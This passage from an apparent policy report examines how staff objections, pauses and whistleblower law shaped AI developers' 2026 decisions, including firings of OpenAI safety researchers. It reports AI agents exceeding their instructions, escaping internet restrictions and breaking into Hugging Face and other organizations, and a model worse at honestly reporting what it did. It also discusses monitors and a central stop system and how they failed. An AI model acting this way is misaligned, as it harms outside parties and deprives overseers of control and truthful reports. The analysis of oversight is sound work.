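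The pause was an output in Schumaker's sense, and OpenAI also changed its policy. It now requires stronger isolation for risky jobs and constant monitoring of the most capable models. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the test had instead been allowed to continue because of doubt.

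There are several possible explanations for the pause:

- **Staff objections.** Employees had noticed the problem since May without getting this response. Some may have argued for a pause in July, but there is no public document showing that such an argument decided the matter.
- **Test results.** The possible Critical rating explains the extra controls on Astra, since the framework requires safeguards during development at that level. It can't explain the shutdowns in July, which came earlier.
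- **An outside complaint.** Hugging Face's disclosure gave OpenAI a victim that was already investigating and had found traces of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter private after that.
- **Publicity.** By 24 July, executives at other AI companies were demanding more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).
- **Legal exposure.** OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, and lawmakers were proposing an AI Kill Switch Act, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*.

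OpenAI probably began the broad pauses because its agents' attack had harmed an outside company. Three sets of internal warnings had led to repairs at most, while the pauses began within days of OpenAI learning of the attack. A completed attack is also much better evidence of danger than a strange message on a server, so OpenAI's leaders could have changed their minds for good reasons. But an employee who had asked for the same two-week pause on 27 June would have been right, and it is hard to believe OpenAI would have agreed.

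OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model output it checks, and it reported great cost and delays to its frontier research. Publicity alone doesn't explain that expense, because the company could have gotten good publicity for less.

Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practices) for several weeks. The rest of its training could continue. The breaches are the most natural explanation for these decisions, but OpenAI's experience may also have influenced them. Anthropic made its disclosure nine days after OpenAI's, and its leaders had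 watched a competitor suffer for missing warnings.

### The alarm that worked and the stop that didn't

The new rules were tested on 20 September, when an OpenAI research model got through a gap in its internet restrictions during training. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

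NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run should have stopped automatically, and that its failure to do so led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped." Staff seem to have wondered whether the run had permission to continue. OpenAI had adopted a rule that uncertainty should stop the work, but the run continued for more than two hours despite the confusion.

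OpenAI then paused tool-using training, evaluation and other work with its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

In November, OpenAI announced a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research job within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction. The software that runs the model needs permission from Control Room before it produces more output. If Control Room fails, the software gets no permission and the model stops. Raj explains that OpenAI put the switch in a central system because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs, so a safety feature in that code could easily disappear. Control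 Room removes one excuse for stopping a job slowly, but a person or another model still has to decide to stop it.

The September pause is better evidence of a change inside OpenAI than the July one. The company's own monitors raised the first alarm, and the pause extended far beyond the run that triggered it. In June, a comparable internal warning hadn't stopped a single test. Publicity may still have contributed. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the pause came after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. California's later lawsuit shows that the company also faced legal risk.

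There is some evidence of impact, Schumaker's highest level. When OpenAI replayed the July activity, its new monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied. September's alarm is more convincing because nobody knew it was coming. The model still escaped in September, so OpenAI had improved at detecting escapes but was not yet good enough at preventing them.

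### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The training pause did not involve this model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent, but was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within the limits of its instructions and at telling users honestly what it had done.

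*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. The Associated Press also attributed the decision to researchers' concerns. These reports make the case the clearest public example from 2026 of staff objecting before a developer decided to withhold a model. The objection reached the output level because OpenAI canceled a planned release.

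Unlike many objectors, the researchers had a measured comparison with the model already on sale. A test showing that the new product misleads users more often than the old one is harder for an executive to dismiss than a general fear about the future. The outcome might have been different if the scores had been good and the researchers had simply felt uneasy.

Sam Altman said on television that the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. That is also plausible. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk might still withhold a model that acts without permission and then gives a false account of its work, because such a model is a defective product as well as a dangerous one. Jain made a related distinction, quoted in Bell's *OpenAI fires researchers who 'mishandled sensitive information'*, saying that OpenAI wants development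 to be safe everywhere but has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users.

The timing gave OpenAI reasons both to skip a release and to go ahead with one. The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House, when looking careful had obvious value. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell, and it planned to build later models on the same base. But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had the better model at the high end, which gave OpenAI more to lose by skipping a release.

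None of this shows whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee played any part. Jain spoke for the decision, but a head of safety systems can announce a delay without having the authority to order one. An advocate at OpenAI would benefit a lot from knowing whether Jain could have stopped the release if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared three early safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if a developer's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic made an especially well-known promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them.

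Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on openness. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of its safety goals and Risk Reports on the dangers of its models.

Under the earlier version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board had the final vote after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's appointees did not yet hold a board majority at the vote on the company's best-known safety promise. They gained one seven weeks later, in April.

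Anthropic argued that a single company's pause could make the world less safe if others kept going. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would fall behind the frontier and become less able to study the most capable models and influence other developers. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Supporters can add that a promise nobody expects the company to keep is worse than an honest statement of what it will do. A company bound by a strict promise is also tempted to interpret test results generously, because it would have to stop if it admitted a danger.

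The objection is that a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close, since a company with a long lead loses little by waiting. If every developer makes caution conditional on being ahead, then in a close race none of them has to pause, and each can cite the others as the reason. Whether a lead is "significant" is also a judgment, made by people with a commercial interest in the answer. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME he worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

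Events later in 2026 weaken Anthropic's argument somewhat but don't refute it. OpenAI paused training twice and gave up a release during intense competition, and it remained one of the leading developers. Anthropic suspended some training for several weeks, though no pledge required it to. But these pauses were short, and the companies could end them when they chose. The old promise had no time limit, so Anthropic might have had to stop for a year if the safeguards took that long to build. Anthropic could reasonably fear a pause of that length even if a company can survive one of 11 days.

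After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic release no new top-level model until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI or someone else caught up. Such a pause would have fit the logic of version 3.0 well, because a company that says it can pause only when it is ahead is best asked to pause while it is ahead.

### Rules that management can rewrite

Suppose a company rule guarantees the researcher the two more weeks of misuse testing she wants, but the head of research wants to launch on 1 March. If he can amend the rule himself, he can cut the testing to one week and accept some embarrassment. If the board has to agree, he must persuade people who may ask why the change is urgent. If the company must also warn a regulator, the researcher gains time, and someone outside the company will hear about the change.

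A company can remove the basis for an objection by rewriting its rules. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and said it would address the subject through other policies. A researcher who thought a new model was dangerously good at manipulating people could no longer argue that it had crossed a threshold in the framework. Even if she was right about the model, the framework no longer required anyone to respond to her objection.

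The law can make it harder for a developer to rewrite its safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is tied to the company's duties under California and EU law. It applies to models released to the public, and in some cases to internal use where a model might evade oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel among those who may propose updates. But they can't quietly drop a subject that the law requires them to cover.

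A safety rule that nobody could change would have its own dangers. OpenAI's managers strengthened their rules within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, and waiting for a regulator's permission would have slowed them down. A sensible arrangement would let managers tighten a rule immediately but require outside consent to loosen it. OpenAI's duty to notify California's attorney general before materially changing the board committee's authority comes closest to this. OpenAI has not disclosed any similar protection for its requirement for approved safety cases, so the managers who introduced it in 2026 could presumably withdraw it when a deadline is close.

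## How staff raise concerns and what protects them

A researcher who loses an argument with the head of research can still take her objection to the safety team, an anonymous line, the board, a regulator or a journalist. The further she goes from her manager, the harder it is for him to suppress the objection, but the more she usually risks. Whistleblower protection makes it illegal to punish an employee who reports specified dangers or violations through specified channels. The law specifies fairly few of these for AI, so she should check that it covers both her concern and her chosen channel before she sends anything.

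### Six routes for a concern

| Route | Who receives the concern | Who can suppress it | What protects the sender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | The sender's direct superior | The manager, by not passing it on | Company policy, and the law if the danger is grave enough |
| Safety team | Staff who assess risks | The team's leaders, or the executives they advise | The same, if the recipient can investigate or fix the problem |
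| Anonymous line | Usually lawyers or compliance staff | Whoever chooses which reports to investigate | Anonymity, unless the details give the sender away |
| Board committee | Directors | Staff who prepare the committee's papers, or its chair | Probably the same law as for a manager |
| Regulator | For example, California's attorney general | The regulator, by not acting | The strongest legal protection |
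| Press | A journalist | Editors, or company lawyers who threaten to sue | Mostly the journalist's promise to keep a source secret |

The first four routes stay inside the company, so the people who answer the concern often have a launch date to meet. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a possible example from a letter by 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives. Citing The New York Times, the members wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

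That account was relayed through several people. If it is accurate, the two employees got access, the lowest of Schumaker's five levels, and little else. OpenAI introduced constant monitoring of its most capable models only after the attack.

An anonymous reporting line helps less at an AI developer than at a supermarket chain, because perhaps a dozen people know enough about a particular training run to describe its faults, and their manager can often guess which of them wrote the report. Some inquiries don't offer anonymity at all. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that WilmerHale's investigation of Sam Altman's dismissal gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew. Nearly all of their colleagues had just signed a letter demanding Altman's return, so anyone with a complaint about him had good reason to keep quiet.

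### What research on fraud suggests

Nobody has enough AI cases to measure which routes work, but economists have studied corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of cases, journalists and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, for 7%.

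Employees who exposed fraud often suffered for it. Of those whose names became known, 82% lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Financial rewards seem to have partly made up for this. In health care, where a whistleblower can collect part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards.

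The study could include only frauds that came to light. Unlike fraud, a dangerous training run may be legal, so an employee who exposes one may get no reward and find no regulator interested in the case. The result still suggests that a developer's staff are likely to see problems that its auditors and directors miss.

The best evidence on internal reports comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which uses more than a million reports that employees of US public companies made through a commercial reporting service. Companies whose staff used the system more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. An increase in use of one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies differ, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over three years.

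Good managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, so the reports themselves may not have prevented any lawsuits. Still, the finding suggests that an unused reporting line is a worse sign than a busy one. If a developer announces that it has received no safety complaints, its staff may have no concerns, or they may not trust the line. It would be more useful for the developer to disclose how many reports arrived, how many it confirmed and what it changed as a result.

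### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI developers pay their staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. Those who signed also had to keep the promise secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee's silence was voluntary.

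*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released most former employees from the agreement. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. He may have signed without reading closely, but the documents made it much harder to blame the clause on a junior lawyer.

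This is one of the clearer cases of an objection changing a commitment. OpenAI had used the agreements for years and withdrew them within about a week of the first report, so publicity is by far the best explanation. Withdrawing them was also easy, since the company delayed no model and lost no sales. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had also illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators.

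### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind, where one still did. Six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. VentureBeat published the full text, which makes four requests of AI companies:

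1. Don't forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

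OpenAI had already agreed to most of the first request. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. It added a commitment on such clauses to its Responsible Scaling Policy that October.

On the second point, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline and published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared seven developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. California has since required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Staff can use these channels to reach the company, but the signatories had also wanted one for reaching an independent organization.

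The third request is hard to verify from a policy document, but OpenAI employees criticized the company publicly in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. No developer appears to have accepted the fourth request, which would require a company to trust employees to decide when its processes had failed.

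### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had also worked on safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. It was not clear what OpenAI thought they had leaked.

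In a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and had shared it with directors after a serious security incident. The company reprimanded him for going to the board. OpenAI later fired him, and he said it cited a document on safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He believed he had removed anything sensitive. He also said the company had told him that the security memo was why he was being fired rather than just warned. OpenAI denied that raising concerns with the board had led to his dismissal.

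Aschenbrenner says he raised concerns through a channel that good governance depends on, and that OpenAI held it against him. He has a stake in the dispute, but his claim is specific enough that the company's records could confirm or refute it, though the public has only his account and the company's denial.

Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with the decision. She denies the discrimination. Here too, outsiders can see that the dismissal followed her objections but not whether the objections caused it.

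### What Korbak, Wang and Balesni had been urging

OpenAI fired Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, around 1 October 2026. Their case is a better test of the routes for raising concerns than the earlier cases because they had used so many of those routes.

Much of their work concerned monitorability, or how well people can follow a model's reasoning. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Staff or other models can read these steps for signs of deception, and investigators learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face attack this way. GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Astra's design sends information from later layers of the network back to earlier ones, so the model can do more thinking before it writes each word. OpenAI reported "a substantial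 decrease" in monitorability in its technical document on Astra. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, replied to critics that Astra's computation between words was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but the critics worried more about what later models would do.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how the three pressed their case. In August, Balesni and others drafted a proposal that developers agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He said he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, had permission to talk about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and argued inside OpenAI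 that METR needed more access. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records, so Korbak dealt with him too, on OpenAI's internal chat system and the encrypted messaging app Signal. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

On 1 September, The Information published a story about Astra's design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Security staff called in several employees, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on. According to Balesni, they said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak, which he denies. About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

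| | Reason each says OpenAI gave | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting; she opened a message by mistake and told the executive within minutes |

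### What OpenAI said and what remains unproven

OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures." After the three published an open letter, OpenAI's research leaders wrote on 9 October that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter." They added that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out," according to the text in Financial Express. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the company told NPR each of the three had broken its policies more than once. OpenAI later told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved app, that using it was not the only reason for the firings, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

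These statements narrow the dispute but don't settle it. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the recipient or the harm. The three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company and deny being The Information's source. Korbak said he got nothing in writing. Nobody can fully check Balesni and Korbak's chats with Greenblatt because the messages have disappeared, so neither side can use them to show whether there was a leak.

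An employment court would look for signs of pretext, meaning a stated reason that hides the real one. Signs include close timing, shifting explanations, and more lenient treatment of other people for the same conduct. The timing here points mainly to the leak inquiry, since the three had been outspoken for months before it began. But an employer can run a genuine inquiry and still treat critics more harshly than others. OpenAI questioned other employees too, and how it treated any who had also used Signal would be among the best evidence. If Wang's account is complete, her conduct also looks like the kind of good-faith mistake that OpenAI said it would forgive, but OpenAI says her account is incomplete.

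On this evidence, no outsider can tell whether OpenAI fired them for their advocacy. Whatever the company intended, it showed its staff that close contact with an outside safety group could become part of a case for dismissal. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it, so colleagues can learn little from the denial. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He has an interest in the claim, but some OpenAI staff have very likely become more careful.

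### The letter to the oversight bodies and the response

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the staff Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve monitorability and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with such groups. They wrote that investigators had never asked them about an allegation, rumored at the time, that someone had shared a memo meant for the board.

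The research leaders said publicly that they agreed with the three recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, and suggested that the quality of the new rules on outside contacts would be an early test. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November, though Balesni had feared that the firings would become an excuse to break with METR.

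But a concern may still go no further than the assessor. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms described by Apollo Research, one of the four assessors. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can at least say so.

In their letter of 29 October, the 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that they sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. Their party was in the minority and couldn't force a reply, but it won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech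 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Democrats as eager to investigate technology companies. From January, its committee chairs will be able to subpoena OpenAI's investigation file.

### Which disclosures the law protects

Three legal schemes matter most to staff at frontier developers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to speed up its passage in September 2026. The bill was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

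| | SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Which dangers qualify | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security lapses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, breaches of federal law on AI, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
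| Who may receive the report | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | The company's own channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, a superior or an internal investigator |
| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees, besides other remedies in state law | Compensation and temporary court orders | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

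SB 53 sets a high bar for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

The researcher who wants two more weeks of misuse testing can write to the attorney general under this part of the law if the missing tests concern biological weapons and she has reasonable cause to think the danger is specific and substantial. She probably can't rely on it if the tests concern fraud against bank customers, even if the fraud would take small sums from thousands of people. She may have a second ground if the company has broken the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow, but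 not if the head of research properly amended the framework first.

Under SB 53, an employee dismissed after reporting a concern has to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The law also requires a large developer to update an anonymous reporter every month on its investigation. The developer must share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except that an executive accused in a report doesn't see that report.

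The EU directive covers more people and offers stronger remedies. If a worker is punished after making a report, the employer must justify the punishment, and the worker doesn't have to prove the motive. She may go public if the authorities don't act within a set period, usually three months, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. Because the directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, a researcher in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels but probably couldn't count on protection from dismissal. Google DeepMind's London staff depend on British law, which covers reports that anyone's health or safety is in danger.

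The proposed federal act would fill a gap in SB 53 by protecting contractors and staff outside safety roles. It would also cover reports of dangers that break no law. The "Right to Warn" signatories' main complaint was that existing protections left these out. The act would not give whistleblowers a share of any fine, an incentive that seems to have mattered in health care. The SEC pays such rewards, but only for information about breaches of securities law. An Anthropic employee who believed the company had lied to its new public shareholders about safety tests might qualify.

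### Whether telling an outside evaluator would count

Suppose the researcher sends her misuse results to METR because she thinks her managers are ignoring them. METR is neither a government body nor part of her company, so SB 53 wouldn't protect the message. The proposed federal act wouldn't either, because it also covers only reports to public bodies and people inside the company.

The EU directive protects only internal reports, reports to an authority and disclosures to the public. A company may appoint an outside organization to run its internal reporting channel. If the developer had appointed METR to do that, a report of an AI Act breach to METR would count as an internal report. Otherwise, a private message to METR would not fit any of the three categories, and the directive would not protect it.

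A company's contract with an evaluator can authorize employees to talk to the evaluator, but authorization is weaker than legal protection because the company usually interprets the contract and can decide afterwards that someone went beyond it. Talking to METR was Korbak's job, but California law would have protected him more clearly if he had instead sent a grave warning about the Hugging Face attack to the attorney general, whom he had no instructions to contact.

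Any of the three who brought a claim under SB 53 would do better to base it on what they had told their superiors. They probably count as covered employees, given their work. They would need to show that they had reported a specific and substantial danger, that they had reasonable grounds for believing it, and that the report contributed to the dismissal. A written warning that Astra's design made a particular kind of escape harder to detect would be stronger than a general argument that the whole industry was losing the ability to monitor its models, which might be too broad.

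In principle, a legislature could easily close this gap by adding approved independent evaluators to the list of recipients and requiring them to protect the information they receive. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand its current proposals before passing them. Developers could also act much more quickly by promising in their contracts not to punish staff for good-faith disclosures to an evaluator.

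### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep secrets, including safety. If a rival with weaker safeguards gets the design of a frontier model, it can build something equally dangerous. Aschenbrenner's own memo argued that OpenAI protected its secrets too poorly. Spying is a real risk. In 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). A company that suspects a leak has to investigate, and it can't exempt everyone who works on safety, because a spy could work there as easily as anywhere else.

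Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they do protect secrets if someone steals a phone. But they also prevent an employer from checking what its staff told an outsider about its most valuable technology. A bank or a defense company would probably have dismissed people for less serious conduct. Evaluators need secrecy too, because developers will stop giving them access if secrets leak through them.

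Employers also have reasons to say little about a dismissal. Publishing the evidence could expose the secret again, lead to a defamation claim or embarrass the people involved. OpenAI could avoid most of these problems by showing its evidence to someone independent, such as a retired judge, who would report only whether the evidence supported the stated reasons for the dismissal. The board's committee could ask for such a review.

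Even the "Right to Warn" signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and should first use a proper anonymous process if one exists. The hard cases are those in which the trade secret is itself the danger. In October 2026, Anthropic told its staff to share information freely with METR, except in categories that included model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks. This rule is much clearer than the one the three researchers say they had at OpenAI, but it would also have kept them from discussing the details of the design change that worried them most.

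## Petitions, resignations and other collective action by staff

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a single afternoon and continued building models, but it could hardly have dismissed 300. Staff who object together are harder to punish and replace, so employees who have failed to persuade their managers privately sometimes turn to petitions and public resignations.

### Where staff get their leverage

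Much of the staff's leverage comes from the scarcity of their skills. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers, and attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and to strong bargaining power, since employers were competing for a limited supply of skilled people. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a late 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that a good AI researcher is worth tens of millions of dollars. It argues that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best people threatened to leave.

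Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that developers are scared their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to retain and hire people. He wants more people to apply this pressure, but there is evidence that threats to leave can work. In 2023, a letter from staff threatening to quit helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI.

Staff also know things that outsiders don't. Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan studied a decade of worker protests over AI in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* and found that workers claim a say because the system affects them, because they built it, or because they know from close up how it behaves. Researchers at a frontier developer rely mostly on the last two reasons. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that no outsider could have seen then.

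The staff who know most about a model's risks don't always have the most leverage over the company. If a researcher who wants two more weeks of misuse testing resigns, the company still releases the model on schedule, with one fewer person to test it. The engineers who run the company's largest training jobs, by contrast, can delay its next model by refusing to work. Safety teams therefore have less leverage than their expertise suggests, unless colleagues elsewhere in the company support them.

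Owning stock weakens employees' bargaining position, because they bear part of the cost of any delay they win. Unstable jobs also made organizing harder, according to *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), a study based on interviews with 44 US tech workers and organizers. Many of those workers were in customer support or gig work, so the finding applies less to sought-after AI researchers. But Astral Codex Ten warns that AI could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and that they may never have this much leverage again.

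### Google's Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Project Maven was a US Defense Department program that used machine learning to identify objects in drone video. Google's role in it became public in March 2018, and executives defended the work as non-offensive. About 4,000 employees, just under 5% of the workforce, signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

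On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Google published a set of AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The staff had won most of what they asked for, though Google finished the contract and said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The protest mainly changed who did the work, because the Pentagon found other contractors.

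Giving way also cost Google fairly little. According to internal emails published by The Intercept, the contract was worth $15 million at first, when Google's parent company had annual revenue of about $111 billion. The emails also included a forecast that it would grow to $250 million a year, so Google gave up promising business that it did not depend on.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Its management had written the pledge and could delete it without anyone else's consent. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and another executive wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

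In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The next month, nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, about 5% of the unit, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. TIME reported in August that they had received no meaningful response.

The demand and the share of staff behind it were close to those of 2018, so neither explains the different result. Google had since become much more interested in government cloud contracts. It had also announced 12,000 job cuts in 2023, which gave employees less reason to think it was afraid of losing them.

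### Google's ethics council

In March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whom some employees accused of hostility to transgender people and immigrants. More than 2,000 employees, about 2% of the workforce, signed a petition to remove her, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

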